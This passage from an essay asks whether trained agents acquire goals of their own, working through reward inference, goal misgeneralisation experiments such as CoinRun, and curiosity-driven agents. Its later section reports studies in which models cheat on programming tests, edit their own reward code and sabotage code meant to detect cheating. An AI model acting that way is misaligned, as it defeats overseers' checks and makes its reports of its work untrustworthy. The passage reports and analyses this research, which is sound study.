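In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She designs its reward with only grass and dirt paths in mind. The robot then meets lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight in. But a reward that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so Alice's choice of reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

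They turn this into a calculation by assuming that designers are fairly good at their job:

probability that she writes a reward, given her true wish ∝ exp(β × value to her of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good a designer she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward to the wish.

Suppose mower C's designer tested it on a lawn with no flowers. C assigns equal probability to three possibilities: she wants short grass and doesn't care about tulips, she wants short grass and wants to keep her tulips, or she wants long grass. She could have written a reward for cutting, or one that rewarded nothing and left the mower idle. Cutting the test lawn is worth 3 to someone who wants short grass and −3 to someone who wants long grass, while idling is worth 0. With β equal to 1, the probability that she writes the cutting reward is e³/(e³ + 1), or about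 0.95, if she wants short grass and about 0.05 if she wants long grass.

After seeing the cutting reward, C gives 49% to each of the two short-grass possibilities and 2% to the third. It has learned a lot about grass but nothing about tulips. If the quickest way to the back lawn goes through the flower bed, a cautious mower will plan for the worse of the two likely cases and drive around the bed.

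Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that reasoned about the designer's intentions entered the lava less often than those that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the methods did much worse when the designer defined the reward using a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

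The method has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will also avoid pleasant surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer instead. The method also needs a list of the designer's possible wishes that includes something close to the true one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by letting the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating all the rewards as evidence about one underlying wish.

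A mower that reasons in this way is more sophisticated than C but has a weaker claim to a goal of its own, because any explanation of why it goes around the tulips has to mention what it thought its designer wanted.

### Selected by reward or aiming at it

Ordinary learners don't reason about their designers. Training changes them until they score well, and people often conclude that the learners want the score. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay from 2019, questions this inference by distinguishing what something has been optimised for from what it is optimising for. Manufacturers have optimised bottle caps to keep bottles shut, but the caps aren't optimising for anything.

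*Utility ≠ Reward* gives the example of a learner rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze. In training, the exit door is always red. Its makers then freeze its policy and put it in mazes with blue doors and various red objects. It might still find the exit, it might twitch and walk into walls, or it might go straight to the red objects in every maze. In the last case, it would be natural to say that its goal was red things. The reward in training would have been the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the reward alone which goal it has.

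The essay also argues more generally that a policy can't be pursuing its reward. The policy chooses an action without direct access to the reward, which the training algorithm uses only afterwards, to adjust the policy. The essay claims that we can't pursue something without such access. This is too strong, because people work for a reputation that they will have after their death, and for that they only need to be able to think about it. The argument does establish that training with a reward isn't enough to make the reward a goal. The learner would also have to represent the reward in some way and act on that representation.

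Alex Turner went further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it and shouldn't be thought of as expressing a goal at all. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has favoured decisions made for the sake of the button.

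One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce machines that seek high reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, a robot that seeks to get rubbish in the bin will do as well in training as one that seeks reward.

This is convincing about what training guarantees, but it depends on the learning algorithm. Turner says his essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. Mower C instead picks movements by their estimated reward.

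Suppose C has a fourth movement, which presses a button on its own casing and produces a reward of 100. One movement in ten is random, so C will press the button by chance about once every forty movements. If its estimate for the button starts at 0, the first press raises it to 0 + 0.25 × (100 − 0) = 25. The estimate for cutting tall grass is at most about 6, so the next time C is in the same situation it will press the button instead of cutting the grass. C would soon meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which is a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

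Turner accepts that some algorithms would end up like this if they tried everything often enough. But he argues that no sensible machine in the real world will try everything, and that its makers should keep the button away from it until it can foresee what pressing the button would do. So whether C pursues reward depends on whether it has ever pressed the button, because until then nothing in its table connects the button with reward.

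The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, according to a forum discussion called *when is reward ever the optimization target*. AlphaZero is a good candidate for such an algorithm because, even after training, its search applies the rules of chess to score any continuation that reaches the end of the game. It therefore uses the definition of winning to choose moves, as it did to learn during training.

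*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed a much more ambitious view, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To keep itself fed, for example, a squirrel needs to perceive nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. On this view, everything a learner acquires is only a means to reward.

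The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and his co-authors ask what could produce intelligence, and their proposal could be right even if the animal it produced cared about nuts rather than reward. But if a learner always did whatever maximised reward, in every situation it could meet, its behaviour would give no reason to think it had any other goal. Real training covers only some situations, so what the learner does in the others has to be found out by observation.

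### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The experimenters then put it in random places.

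The trained agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The reward was correct, but it hadn't distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end, because the two always came together in training.

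Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Over 1,000 games, their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably collected coins only by accident.

A little variety in training made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues' agent was much more likely to go for the coin when the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues' agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with the coin only in the last fifth. According to *CoinRun* (2023), another algorithm learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the new levels, without any information about reward there.

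Langosco and colleagues then tried to find out what their agent was pursuing. The agent had an actor, which chose the movements, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was coming and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the experimenters let the character walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but it isn't obvious whether the agent's own goal was to reach the wall, as the critic's estimates suggest, or to go right, as the actor did.

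In another experiment, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests in a maze, and opening each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

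The agent's key collecting bears directly on whether a learner acquires only means. In training, keys were valuable only because they opened chests. If the agent had learned to collect them purely as a means, it should have stopped when it had enough, but it kept going. Collecting keys had been a means to the designers' end, and now it guided the agent's behaviour by itself, much as some people keep saving long after they have any use for the money.

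### Following the wrong leader

The coin experiment was designed to produce this failure, but Shah and colleagues describe an accidental case, in an agent that other researchers had trained to learn from a companion. The agent moved around a three-dimensional landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert companion often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the companion.

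Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, kept losing points, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

The agent could observe the rewards it had just received, so it could have noticed the losses and tried another order, as its designers would have wanted. *Utility ≠ Reward* treats this direct access to reward as a requirement for pursuing it, but access wasn't enough to make the agent do so. In training, following the companion had always been a good way to score, and the agent had apparently learned to follow rather than to check whether following worked.

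An agent that is still learning can correct such a mistake. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent received a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough standing. But when the experimenters prevented trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and had no chance to learn to leave some standing.

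These results show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. They define it without assuming any inner desire. In their sense, a system has a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, so an agent can have several goals at once. During training, the coin agent had the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end.

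### What language models pick up in training

Shah and colleagues found a harmless example in Gopher, a large language model. They showed it ten sums, each with two unknown numbers that it had to ask the user about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often followed the pattern of the examples and asked "What's 6?" before answering.

The newer language model that fetched useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes may have carried over a habit in much the same way.

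Other recent work suggests that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same code, but the users had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples did not show the same broad change.

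This was training by example, without a reward. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported a related result for reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those tricks earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to help detect cheating. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as readily, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

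In both studies, models trained on much the same outputs developed different dispositions depending on how the training presented those outputs. This supports Turner's claim that a reward doesn't specify what a learner will care about, but it is weaker evidence that these models have goals. A model that has learned to write like an untrustworthy assistant might give the same answers without aiming at anything in particular.

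Language models also make it harder to dismiss the idea that a machine might pursue reward itself. Turner's robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Evidence that models tamper with their rewards is limited so far. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an earlier experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery of users' political views, and then gave it the chance to edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Models cheat on tests much more often, but a model that fakes a test result may want the reward, want to look successful or just be repeating a trick that worked.

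### Machines that set their own goals

Some researchers give a machine no task, only a general motivation, and let it find things to do. Blank and colleagues' robot, for example, was to look for situations neither too easy nor too hard to predict. Cédric Colas and colleagues (2022) call agents that generate goals and learn to achieve them "autotelic".

Suppose mower E has no instructions to cut anything. It picks places in the garden and practises getting to them, and it prefers whichever place it is improving at fastest. After forty attempts at each of three places, its record is:

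| Place | Successes in first 20 attempts | Successes in next 20 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| The gap between the flower beds | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| The top of the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

E therefore practises getting into the gap. Once it can do that every time, it stops improving and moves on to something else. Nobody told it to go to the gap, and its designer may not know that the gap exists. An explanation of what E is doing at a given time has to refer to E's own record of successes.

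But the designer wrote the rule that favours improvement. She also decided that goals would be places and what would count as reaching one. E can choose any destination, but it can't decide to protect the hedgehogs. Giving it a richer set of possible goals, such as anything a sentence can describe, would greatly widen these limits but not remove them.

A general motivation is also a proxy for what the designer wants. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward for playing well, only a bonus for reaching situations it had failed to predict. New scenery is hard to predict, so the agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level. The following year, Yuri Burda and colleagues used a similar bonus to encourage an agent to explore a virtual maze. When they added a television whose channel the agent could change, its progress through the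 maze slowed drastically, because the random pictures were always hard to predict and kept earning it the bonus.

People don't choose to be curious. If a child's interest in beetles is still her own, then E's goals can't be dismissed as merely derived just because they follow from a rule it didn't choose. A better reason to discount them is that they affect so little of what E does. E drops the gap as a goal as soon as it stops improving, and being in the gap makes no difference to anything else it does. A child who likes beetles will also read about them, save up for a magnifying glass and object when someone steps on one.

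### An error or a goal?

Nobody planned the coin agent's tendency to run to the end of the level. One could call it the agent's own goal, since the designers wanted something else and the agent must have got it from somewhere. But it may just be an error, which calling it a goal makes sound better than it is.

The second view is partly right, because "misgeneralisation" only makes sense relative to what the designers wanted. If a customer had ordered a machine that runs to the right-hand end of video-game levels, the same network would have been a success. Similarly, what counts as a mistake by a vending machine depends on whether it is in the United States or Panama.

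But for the same reason, behaviour that is called an error may still be directed at a goal. The network does the same thing for either customer, so if it has the goal of reaching the end, it has that goal in both cases. The customer's wishes determine only whether she is pleased. Using contraception is an error if people's purpose is to spread their genes, but they use it for reasons of their own.

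The first view would also count some malfunctions as goals. Suppose one of mower A's wheels sticks and the mower drives in circles. No designer wanted circles, but A hasn't acquired a goal of making them. Whether or not a designer intended it, a result is a goal only if it helps explain what the machine does, at least in the sense that the machine tends to find another way to reach it when something blocks the first.

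A goal can be the machine's own even if its designer intended it. Langosco and colleagues' other agents, which had seen a few coins in random places, learned to go for the coin. The same kind of training produced the same kind of network in both cases, so it would be odd if only the agents that did something unintended had goals of their own. A daughter who becomes a doctor, as her parents hoped, may want the career as much as one whose parents opposed it. Goal misgeneralisation gives an observer unusually good evidence that a goal is the machine's own, because the machine's behaviour differs from what the designer intended.

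Some of these experiments give stronger evidence than others. Reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level mostly requires going right and jumping over things, so the agent may have learned something close to a routine. The key collector is a stronger case, since it had to find its way to keys in mazes it hadn't seen. Another stronger case is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. It went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was somewhere else.

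They also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to sample paths on a small grid, where a lower score means a better fit. A path to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as an agent's and 30 as a device's, so by this calculation it was almost certainly an agent's. A path that failed because the start had moved scored 72 and 69, so it was probably a device's. This supports the distinction between pursuing the wrong goal and merely breaking down, though the experimenters constructed the paths for this test and did not run the calculation on CoinRun.

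By the definition used for the mowers, the maze agents arguably have modest goals of their own, because one can explain and predict where they go by referring to corners or keys, without mentioning what anyone wanted. Butlin's condition, that the agent must have learned from the later consequences of its actions, does not exclude them, because they learned by reinforcement. Someone who also requires a goal to involve foresight, or to hold up when the agent reflects on it, will say that they have none, and these experiments don't count against that stricter view.

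Whether such a goal lasts depends partly on whether the learning continues. The tree-chopping agent changed its behavior because the reward its designers set was still shaping it. The agent that followed the anti-expert was no longer being trained, so although it could observe its losses, they could not change its weights, and it kept following.
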